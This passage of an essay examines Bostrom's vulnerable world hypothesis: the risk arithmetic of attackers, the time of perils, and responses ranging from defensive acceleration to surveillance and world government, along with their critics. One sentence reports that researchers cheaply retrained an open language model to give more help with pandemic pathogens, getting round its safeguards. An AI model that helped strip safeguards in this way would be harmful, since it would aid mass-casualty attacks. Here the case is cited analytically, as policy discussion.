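According to Bostrom, nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to kill 15 percent of humanity. If one person can kill everybody, one attacker is enough. If each attacker can kill a million people, it takes about 1,200. Bostrom proposes treating each order of magnitude in this number as about equally likely, so that 1 to 10 attackers is about as likely as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000.

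Suppose *R* people would attack. Halving *R* prevents devastation only if the number required is between *R*/2 and *R*. On a logarithmic scale, that interval is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, however large *R* is. If the range from one attacker to *R* covers *k* orders of magnitude, the relative reduction in risk is:

0.3 ÷ *k*

This gives 10 percent if *R* is 1,000 (*k* = 3) and 5 percent if *R* is a million (*k* = 6), which matches Bostrom's figures.

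The result assumes that the number required could be as high as *R*. Bostrom also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them had a weapon that could kill at least a million people, 1,200 of them would be enough. Halving their number would leave more than 4,000, so it would not reduce the risk.

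Bostrom and Sotos differ partly because Bostrom calculates whether there are enough attackers, while Sotos calculates how soon one of them acts. Even in Sotos's model, having fewer attackers helps less as time passes. Halving a hazard of 1 percent a year reduces the chance of catastrophe over 20 years from 18 to 10 percent, but over 500 years only from 99.3 to 92 percent. Reducing the number of willing attackers is therefore most useful when the protection lag is short. Bostrom makes a similar exception for the first few years of a technology that only specialists in certain laboratories can use, when closer screening of job applicants could noticeably reduce the risk.

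### If the risk is uncertain, clustered or falling

Sotos says letting *P* vary around its average can only make survival less likely. He is right if *P* varies from person to person, since one person certain to attack will end civilization however peaceful everyone else is. But if everyone has the same *P* and nobody knows what it is, the uncertainty makes long survival more likely than the average rate suggests.

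The political scientist Matthew Rendall illustrates this in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the risk of human extinction at 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high, and at 0.01 percent a year the chance of surviving that long is 37 percent. If the two rates are equally likely to be right, the chance is about 18 percent, whereas calculating it from the average of the two rates would give 0.4 percent. The chance of surviving for a very long time therefore depends mostly on how likely the annual risk is to be low.

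Rendall also objects to treating every danger as a risk that recurs each year. Nuclear war can happen in any year that nuclear weapons exist, but some dangers are transitions that humanity has to get through only once. Others may turn out to be impossible, and whether they are possible does not change from year to year. A finite protection lag resembles a long transition, while a permanent vulnerability is a continuing risk unless the world stabilizes it.

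The basic formula also assumes that attacks are independent. Bostrom expects that with easy nukes, one attack would prompt others, because the idea would then occur to potential attackers everywhere. Copying makes little difference if the first attack is enough to devastate civilization, but it can matter a great deal if devastation takes several. Suppose it takes ten attacks within a decade, and there are two per decade on average. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more in a given decade is about 1 in 20,000. If they come in waves of ten, with one wave every fifty years on average, the average number of attacks is the same, but the chance is 18 percent.

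Sotos leaves out near misses, but people might learn from a failed attack, and what they learn affects the long-term risk. Suppose each attack has a 10 percent chance of devastating civilization, and after every failure governments halve how often attacks occur. Catastrophe then takes much longer to arrive but is still certain, because another attack will always come eventually. If each failure instead teaches defenders enough to halve the chance that the next attack succeeds, civilization has an 81 percent chance of surviving forever. A permanent vulnerability limits how far defenders can reduce that chance of success.

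### The time of perils

People disagree about whether the hazard will fall. Some think humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", when existential risk is high because technology has given people the power to destroy themselves. On this view, the risk will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Ord is the best-known recent defender of the idea. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He argues that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom and that this cannot continue, so within a few centuries people will either make themselves safe or lose their future. He thinks the risk could keep falling without ever-increasing effort, because good institutions and a better understanding of the dangers would help for many centuries. Technology may also reach a limit, after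 which no new dangers appear.

The ceiling is less reassuring if some vulnerability is permanent. People would still have the black balls they had already drawn. The hazard would level off at the rate those produced, so *H* would still grow without limit.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect such a large fall in risk. If technology made the present dangerous, more powerful technology might well make the future worse. He examines three reasons for optimism:

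- **Wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so uniting them all would make each government's concern for human survival at most about twenty times greater. He thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than that.
- **Wealth.** In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people gain less and less from extra consumption as they get richer, so they spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that the model blames the risk on consumption, whereas the worst dangers come from technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a system for deflecting asteroids could push one toward the Earth. And societies may spend far less on safety than the model assumes.
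- **Space settlement.** Other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that settlements in the solar system would stop a determined group from spreading a pandemic to them, and settlements around other stars are probably many millennia away.

Thorstad does not assess the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing the other risks.

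In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Rendall answers the point about settlements by arguing that great distances would make war between them difficult and mostly pointless. Dangerous ideas and software could still travel by radio, but some groups would settle other planets to get away from everyone else and would refuse contact. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

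The arithmetic supports Rendall if the settlements are independent. Suppose that, on average, each one lasts 1,000 years and founds a new one every 500 years. Every settlement eventually fails, but a population that starts with one settlement has a 50 percent chance of lasting forever, and a population that starts with ten has a 99.9 percent chance. So humanity can survive even if the hazard on each planet never falls.

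Rendall's reply is weakest in assuming independence, especially in the first centuries. Readers of Rendall's post pointed out that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and that early settlements would depend on advanced technology and perhaps on supplies from Earth. More settlements would also mean more places where someone might trigger something like vacuum decay. The reply is therefore stronger for a distant future in which people have settled other star systems than for the next few centuries, when Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall.

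### What reducing risk today is worth

The dispute affects how much people gain by preventing a catastrophe now. Thorstad begins with a simple model in which every century is worth *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing has value after extinction. Somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, which raises humanity's chance of getting through the century by *fr*. A humanity that gets through can expect value of *v*/*r*, so the reduction is worth:

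*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. The size of *r* cancels out because a higher risk today also means a shorter future to save. Pessimism about risk therefore doesn't make reducing it more valuable, though people often assume it does. If later centuries are worth more than this one, pessimism makes the reduction less valuable.

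A time of perils changes the result dramatically. If the risk is 20 percent per century now, Thorstad's formula gives these values, in centuries of human life, for reducing this century's risk by a tenth:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

If the risk never falls, the value is 0.1.

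The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objected that the time of perils can matter even if it is unlikely. The table supports him, since a 1 percent chance of the most favorable case is worth 1.6 centuries, 16 times the value if the risk never falls. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), based on the possibility that the future will contain 10^52 people.

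Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that even a probability of 1 percent needs an argument. The favorable case requires the risk to be very high now, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then to stay low for perhaps a million years or more. He thinks the probability of all three could be far below 1 percent. Yetter-Chappell answered that Thorstad's original paper had only called the case for the time of perils inconclusive, and that this is no reason to ignore it. Yetter-Chappell's logic is correct, but the answer still depends, as Thorstad says, on a probability that nobody has done much to justify.

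A permanent vulnerability that the world never stabilizes rules out the favorable case. Suppose people could remove a 10 percent chance of extinction this century. If a permanent vulnerability then leaves a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year, humanity can expect to survive another 1,000 years, so removing the present risk adds 100 years on average. If the later risk were one in a million a year, removing the present risk would add 100,000 years on average.

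Risk reductions that last are worth much more in such a world. If the risk is 20 percent per century, halving it for this century alone is worth half a century, while halving it in every century is worth five centuries. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends Thorstad's model to reductions that last for different lengths of time.

These calculations are about extinction, but most disasters that devastate civilization would leave survivors. Rendall points out that even if nuclear war destroyed civilization, people might live on for a very long time. Suppose a permanent vulnerability devastates civilization after an average of 100 good years, and recovery takes 200. People would then live in good times for about a third of their history. Preventing extinction could still be worth a great deal, because it would make all the later recoveries possible, but each recovery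 would bring back the technology that causes the next collapse.

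## What can be done when protection is late or impossible

Few responses work equally well whether protection is late or impossible. The main ones compare as follows:

| Response | If protection is late | If protection is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up protection | Shortens the lag | Brings partial relief at best |
| Delaying the destructive technology | Shortens the lag, unless it also delays protection | Postpones the danger |
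| Restricting knowledge and materials | Helps while something essential is scarce | Helps until the scarcity ends |
| Giving up a line of research | Can end once protection is ready | Has to last forever |
| Deterrence | Restrains most governments, but not attackers with nothing to lose | The same, with no end date |
| Hardening and dispersal | Limits the damage in the meantime | Limits the damage permanently |
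| Preventive policing | Can end once protection is ready | Has to last forever |
| Global governance | Can be temporary | Has to last forever |

### Gaining time

Differential technological development suits a finite lag because delaying the weapon or speeding up protection shortens it. Suppose a weapon is due in 2040 and protection in 2070. Delaying the weapon by five years and bringing protection forward by ten halves the lag to 15 years. But if slower research on viruses delayed both a biological weapon and the vaccines against it by five years, the lag would stay the same.

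If protection is impossible, applying the same principle can still reduce the risk. A defense that stops nine attacks in ten is inadequate if a single success is devastating, but it cuts the annual risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and raises the median time to catastrophe from about 70 years to about 700. Delaying the weapon also gives governments time to negotiate a treaty or build the institutions to enforce one.

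Researchers sometimes defend dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that if their work made no difference to when the discovery was made, it would be a waste of time and money. He also recognizes that delay can harm people who are aging and dying now, if more advanced technology could have helped them.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). It means speeding up the development of technologies that make defense easier without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people check claims they read online. He argues that people can stay both safe and independent where defense is easy, as the Swiss did in their mountains, but that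 where attack is easy they need a powerful protector, who may become a danger to them.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin added two measures in case defenses against advanced AI are not ready in time. The first is legal liability for harm that AI causes. The second, if liability is not enough, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week, and each approval would cover all the chips or none. The pause would depend on global governance, so it would stabilize the vulnerability without closing it. It could cover a short protection lag, but not one of fifty years.

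The objection in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, that defense has to succeed in every relevant domain, also applies to Buterin's plan. If the chance of developing adequate defenses were 90 percent in each of ten independent domains, the chance of succeeding in all ten would be only 35 percent. This is a good reason not to rely on defense alone. But success in nine domains would still be valuable, because governments could then concentrate their inspections and restrictions on the tenth.

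In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that developers should not widely release a dual-use capability (one that can be used for both good and harm) if it could cause a catastrophe and favors attackers. If it helps defenders more, wide access can make everyone safer. By this rule, an AI system with expert knowledge of virology should be available only to people with a good reason to use it, while a tool that repairs ordinary software should be available to almost anyone. A restricted capability can become safe to release once protection is in place, but if protection is impossible, the restriction has to continue indefinitely.

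Somebody also has to pay for defenses. Nielsen points out that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make protective work profitable enough for markets to supply it. In *Which Future?*, a later essay, Nielsen (2026) observes that companies provide safety well when customers quickly see the harm and can blame somebody for it. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Companies do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Preparations for a rare catastrophe have both problems. As one remedy, he suggests a tax on the harm AI systems cause, similar to a carbon tax, though he thinks future harm would be difficult to include.

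### Restricting knowledge and materials

Secrecy usually fails if many people can make or reveal the same discovery. If each of 20 laboratories independently has a 5 percent chance of publishing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With 100 laboratories, it is over 99 percent. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish work on nuclear fission, but others refused. Scientists' dispute over whether to publish bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have.

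Restricting materials can work for much longer. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said that anyone who had the plutonium could easily make a crude bomb. Decades later, no terrorist group is known to have built one, mainly because governments guard plutonium and enriched uranium and both are hard to produce. Such restrictions protect people even if nothing can defend against a nuclear explosion, but only while the materials stay hard to produce. They would not have helped in the easy nukes story, where the ingredients are everywhere.

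For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. He also favors background checks for some laboratory staff, better tracking of important equipment and stronger protection for whistleblowers. He notes that under existing rules, someone refused by one country can go to another with laxer rules, and that the rules mostly cover samples of dangerous microbes, although information and equipment are becoming more important.

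Restrictions built into a product are weak if anyone can copy and modify it. Nielsen cites work in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available language model to give much more help with pandemic pathogens. The model's developers could not recall it because people already had their own copies.

### Giving up a line of research

People can avoid a vulnerability by never developing the destructive technology. This approach is most promising when they recognize the danger early, few groups have the necessary skills and the benefits are small. Mirror bacteria meet all three conditions, which helps explain why so many scientists agreed that nobody should make them. If protection is impossible, the restraint has to last as long as anyone could build the technology, and more people will be able to build it as tools improve.

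Giving up a particular application is much easier than giving up the knowledge behind it. Nielsen gives the example of quantum mechanics, which made nuclear weapons possible but also semiconductors and much of molecular biology. Banning the physics in 1925 to prevent the weapons would have meant losing the rest too. Bostrom also rejects a halt to all technological research as unrealistic, but he opposes work on laser isotope separation because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for easier bomb-making.

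### Deterrence and changing people's motives

Deterrence between governments can work even if nobody can ever protect a city, but it then has to work in every crisis.

Governments could also try to change what people want. The astronomer Ćirković favors deradicalization, meaning programs that draw people away from violent movements. Bostrom sees more hope in changing motives when the conflict is between states, because there are few decision-makers. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that trusted each other as much as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives would usually achieve little against type-1 vulnerabilities, where even one remaining attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

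Making people more altruistic is also unpromising for type-2b vulnerabilities. Bostrom imagines a harmful action that saves each person who takes it a certain share of their income, and devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half the world. If doubling people's altruism raised the saving needed to tempt them from 1 percent to 2 percent, it would prevent disaster only when the action saved between those amounts.

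### Hardening and dispersal

Defenses that work against any germ can reduce the damage from pathogens nobody has identified, so they are useful whether a specific cure is late or impossible. Nielsen compares them to fire safety, where people use slow-burning materials, install alarms and pay for fire brigades instead of trying to make matches that can light only harmless fires. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, or about $940 per person.

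He also mentions the researcher Carl Shulman's observation that a high-security biological laboratory costs about $1,000 per square foot, roughly the same as property in San Francisco. If biological disasters became common, a rich society might be able to secure all its buildings, but doing so worldwide would be much harder. At that price, even 100 square feet of secure space for each of eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, around seven years of world output. Filters and respirators are far cheaper, so most of the world would have to depend on them.

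Spreading to other planets would protect humanity better than any building could, but it might not happen soon enough. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the philosopher Michael Huemer discusses how one person might someday be able to destroy humanity. A reader suggested that people might have settled several planets by then. Huemer replied that humanity seems much closer to world-destroying weapons than to permanent settlements elsewhere. Settlement is therefore more likely to help against a permanent vulnerability that arises centuries from now than against one that arises this century.

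### Bostrom's case for policing and global governance

None of these responses works against every kind of lasting vulnerability. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilize the world would require both near-perfect preventive policing and global governance strong enough to hold states to their agreements even when they had good reasons to break them.

How reliable the policing must be depends on the weapon. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass destruction, and each of these 8,000 people tries once. If a single success would devastate civilization, the police can miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000 to keep the total risk below 1 percent. If each attack would kill a million people, stopping seven out of eight would limit the deaths to a billion, just below 15 percent of humanity. Even then, the loss of a thousand cities could push world GDP below Bostrom's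 threshold.

Policing also has to work everywhere. If one country refused to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, an attacker could build a pandemic weapon there and kill billions of people elsewhere. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Policing individuals would not stop governments from launching a safe first strike. A world authority could order governments to dismantle their weapons and could send inspectors to check, or it could keep some weapons itself in case anyone cheated.

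Bostrom argues that the authority would only have to prevent civilizational devastation, and that the policing would only have to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. He also says a single superpower could fill the role if it were strong enough to impose emergency measures on everyone else. Most people would find that less acceptable than a treaty, but his argument is about what would stabilize the world rather than what would be legitimate.

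#### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's most extreme example of preventive policing is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name he chose for its Orwellian sound. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to AI programs that check the wearer's activity and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

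Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. Americans spend about seven times as much per person on fire safety. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, nearly as much as a shield like Golden Dome might cost over twenty years. He thinks the system might even save money overall by preventing ordinary crime, so the main objection to it is political.

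After attacks had destroyed several cities, many people might accept even harsher measures. Bostrom thinks the public in the easy nukes story would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. If a vulnerability came without such a dramatic warning, governments might never get enough support to act.

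#### Why waiting may be too late

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the system after a dangerous technology appeared. Building a reliable one would take many years, and there might be only days or hours of warning. He imagines, for example, a blogger who explains how anyone could turn a laboratory's newly published result into a weapon of mass destruction.

International agreements can take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers understood the danger of nuclear annihilation, yet countries spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, and decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer, as Bostrom acknowledges, but no country's security depended on the chemicals they banned. Nuclear disarmament would probably be the better comparison for a future weapon that gave its owner a decisive military advantage.

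As a compromise, he proposes building the monitoring system in advance but leaving most of it switched off. He recognizes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a future government could switch the system on for its own purposes. To reduce that danger, several independent bodies could each hold part of the authority to use the system, and officials could see only the information they needed.

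The rule for sharing this authority affects both the risk that a tyrant captures the system and the risk that it fails in an emergency. Suppose five bodies each have a 5 percent chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control. If all five must agree before anyone can use the system, the chance that the tyrant controls it is about one in three million. But if each body also has a 5 percent chance of being unable to respond in an emergency, the system has a 23 percent chance of failing when it is needed. If any three of the five are enough, both risks are about 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the bodies fail independently, but a coup or a popular ideology could capture several at once.

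### The objections

#### Whether such a technology is likely

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias (2018), he wrote that he had not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or any other means of harm. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on a lethality index and found rifles and nuclear weapons about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg also found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

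This is good evidence against a steady increase, but weaker evidence against a sudden jump. Someone extrapolating from records of conventional bombs would not have predicted Hiroshima, where one bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful as any before it. But that jump gave power to governments, not individuals. Nielsen thinks bioengineering is now making enormous destruction plausible for smaller groups, though this is a judgment about what they could do, not a record of attacks.

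Hanson also worries about basing policy on unlikely extremes, because equally extreme scenarios can count against stronger government. Bostrom partly agrees, since he makes the strength of his argument roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* pointed out that critics often overlook this condition and treat Bostrom as recommending mass surveillance outright. But a small probability can still justify burdensome precautions if the possible loss is large enough, so the dispute also depends on how much harm the precautions could do.

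#### Tyranny that lasts

A world government could make tyranny much harder to end. On Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime's survival depends on succession, because later leaders may not share the founders' beliefs. Such a regime could keep its future leaders away from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind its rivals. If there were no rival states, it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind. Caplan therefore considered movement toward world government the main political danger, and said the main technological danger was anything that helped solve the succession problem.

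Bostrom himself names similar dangers. Surveillance could help despots survive a rebellion, and a world government would create a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology captured it, they might never allow another country to show a better way to live. He still thinks the risk may be worth taking, and suggests that a system built carefully in calm times could prevent a worse one built in panic.

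A world government could also cause lasting harm without being cruel. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that it might decay, or might forbid the settlement of space and so remove one of the best protections against extinction. He thinks present forms of government are too incompetent at that scale to last long. He worries more about a competent government with the wrong goals, which might keep its citizens comfortable while humanity slowly shrank toward extinction.

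#### The missing alternative

Huemer is a libertarian, but he considers the argument for Bostrom's proposal one of the few good arguments against his own position. He writes that technology keeps giving people larger effects at lower cost, and that they can use almost all of it for harm. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people somebody will want to. Huemer thinks targeted restrictions will fail because nobody can anticipate every dangerous technology. He expects defenses to fail for the same reason, and because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. The remaining option on his list is constant monitoring of everyone, especially government officials. He asks his readers to suggest a better alternative.

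His argument against defense is too general, because cheap and powerful technology can help defenders as well as attackers. Missile defense, his example, costs more than the missiles it must stop, but encrypting data takes far less computation than breaking the encryption.

Some readers suggested making manufacturers liable for misuse of their products so that they would vet their customers. Liability could prevent many ordinary crimes, but no company could pay damages for the end of civilization. Others hoped that better education or genetic changes would make people less destructive. Huemer answered that culture already teaches people not to murder, yet murders still happen. Moral progress could make attackers rarer, but perhaps not rare enough if each of eight billion people could destroy everyone.

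Nielsen suspects there are other solutions, and is looking for surveillance that would prevent catastrophes while protecting people's freedom at least as well as today's laws do. He wants the design to enforce the limits on surveillance, so that nobody has to trust the people in charge. Some of the methods he lists in *Which Future?* already exist in early forms. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can check an encrypted DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences without decrypting it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a country could convince inspectors that a warhead was real without revealing its design. Nielsen says nobody yet knows how to build a complete system this way. These methods also work best where inspectors already know what to look for, so they would do less against an attack nobody had thought of.

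#### Controlling industries instead of people

Another intermediate option is to solve AI control, which means keeping powerful AI systems under human control. In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this only delays the inevitable need for global coordination. In his view, if people never learn to manage destructive technologies together, some later invention will destroy them even if AI does not. He still thinks work on AI control is very valuable, partly because AI could help people coordinate as well as make weapons.

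Suppose uncontrolled AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying civilization, and people who survive it have a 50 percent chance of learning to coordinate before the next danger arrives. Solving AI control then raises their chance of lasting success from 40 to 50 percent. If they had no chance of ever coordinating, solving AI control would only gain them time. Anything that postpones a permanent vulnerability is likewise valuable because it gives people more time to learn to coordinate.

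In an online discussion of the essay, he imagined a single agency that controlled all technology invented after 1950. It would guard the factories that make computer chips and other advanced equipment. Criminals would need hundreds of people to build a rival industry, so the agency could watch for large groups and leave other people's private lives alone. Several readers were horrified and asked how anyone could remove such an agency from power. One added that controls on nuclear technology had not stopped North Korea. He replied that he was describing what was possible, not what people should try to create.

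Controlling industry is an alternative to watching everyone only if the weapon needs large factories or rare equipment. Nuclear weapons do, and so far the most advanced AI systems do too. The weapon in the easy nukes story does not, and an engineered pathogen might eventually need only a small laboratory. For weapons like those, the only options left may be very close monitoring or accepting a high risk.

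### When control has to be permanent

A permanent vulnerability makes the case for control permanent, because the danger returns as soon as control ends. It also makes the cost permanent. Suppose that, without control, the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year. A worldwide system cuts this to 0.1 percent but adds a 0.2 percent chance each year that somebody turns it into a lasting tyranny. The chance of each outcome happening first is:

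| Period | Catastrophe without control | Catastrophe with control | Tyranny with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 39% | 5% | 9% |
| 500 years | 99% | 26% | 52% |

Over a 50-year protection lag, the system cuts the chance of a disastrous outcome from 39 to 14 percent. Over 500 years it still helps, but the chance is 78 percent, and tyranny is twice as likely as catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about whether tyranny is as bad as the death of a billion people. But capture, like any constant risk, becomes nearly certain if the system has to run forever. A permanent system therefore needs much better safeguards than a temporary one, and they have to keep improving.

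If protection is only late, people also need a way to end control once protection arrives. Officials may want to keep their powers, and can always say that some other danger remains. A law could make the system expire every ten years unless legislators voted to renew it, and could require independent scientists to report on whether protection was ready. Such a law would help only while legislators could still refuse to renew the system. If somebody had already turned it into a tyranny, people would not gain the power to end it when protection arrived, even though the original reason for control would be gone.
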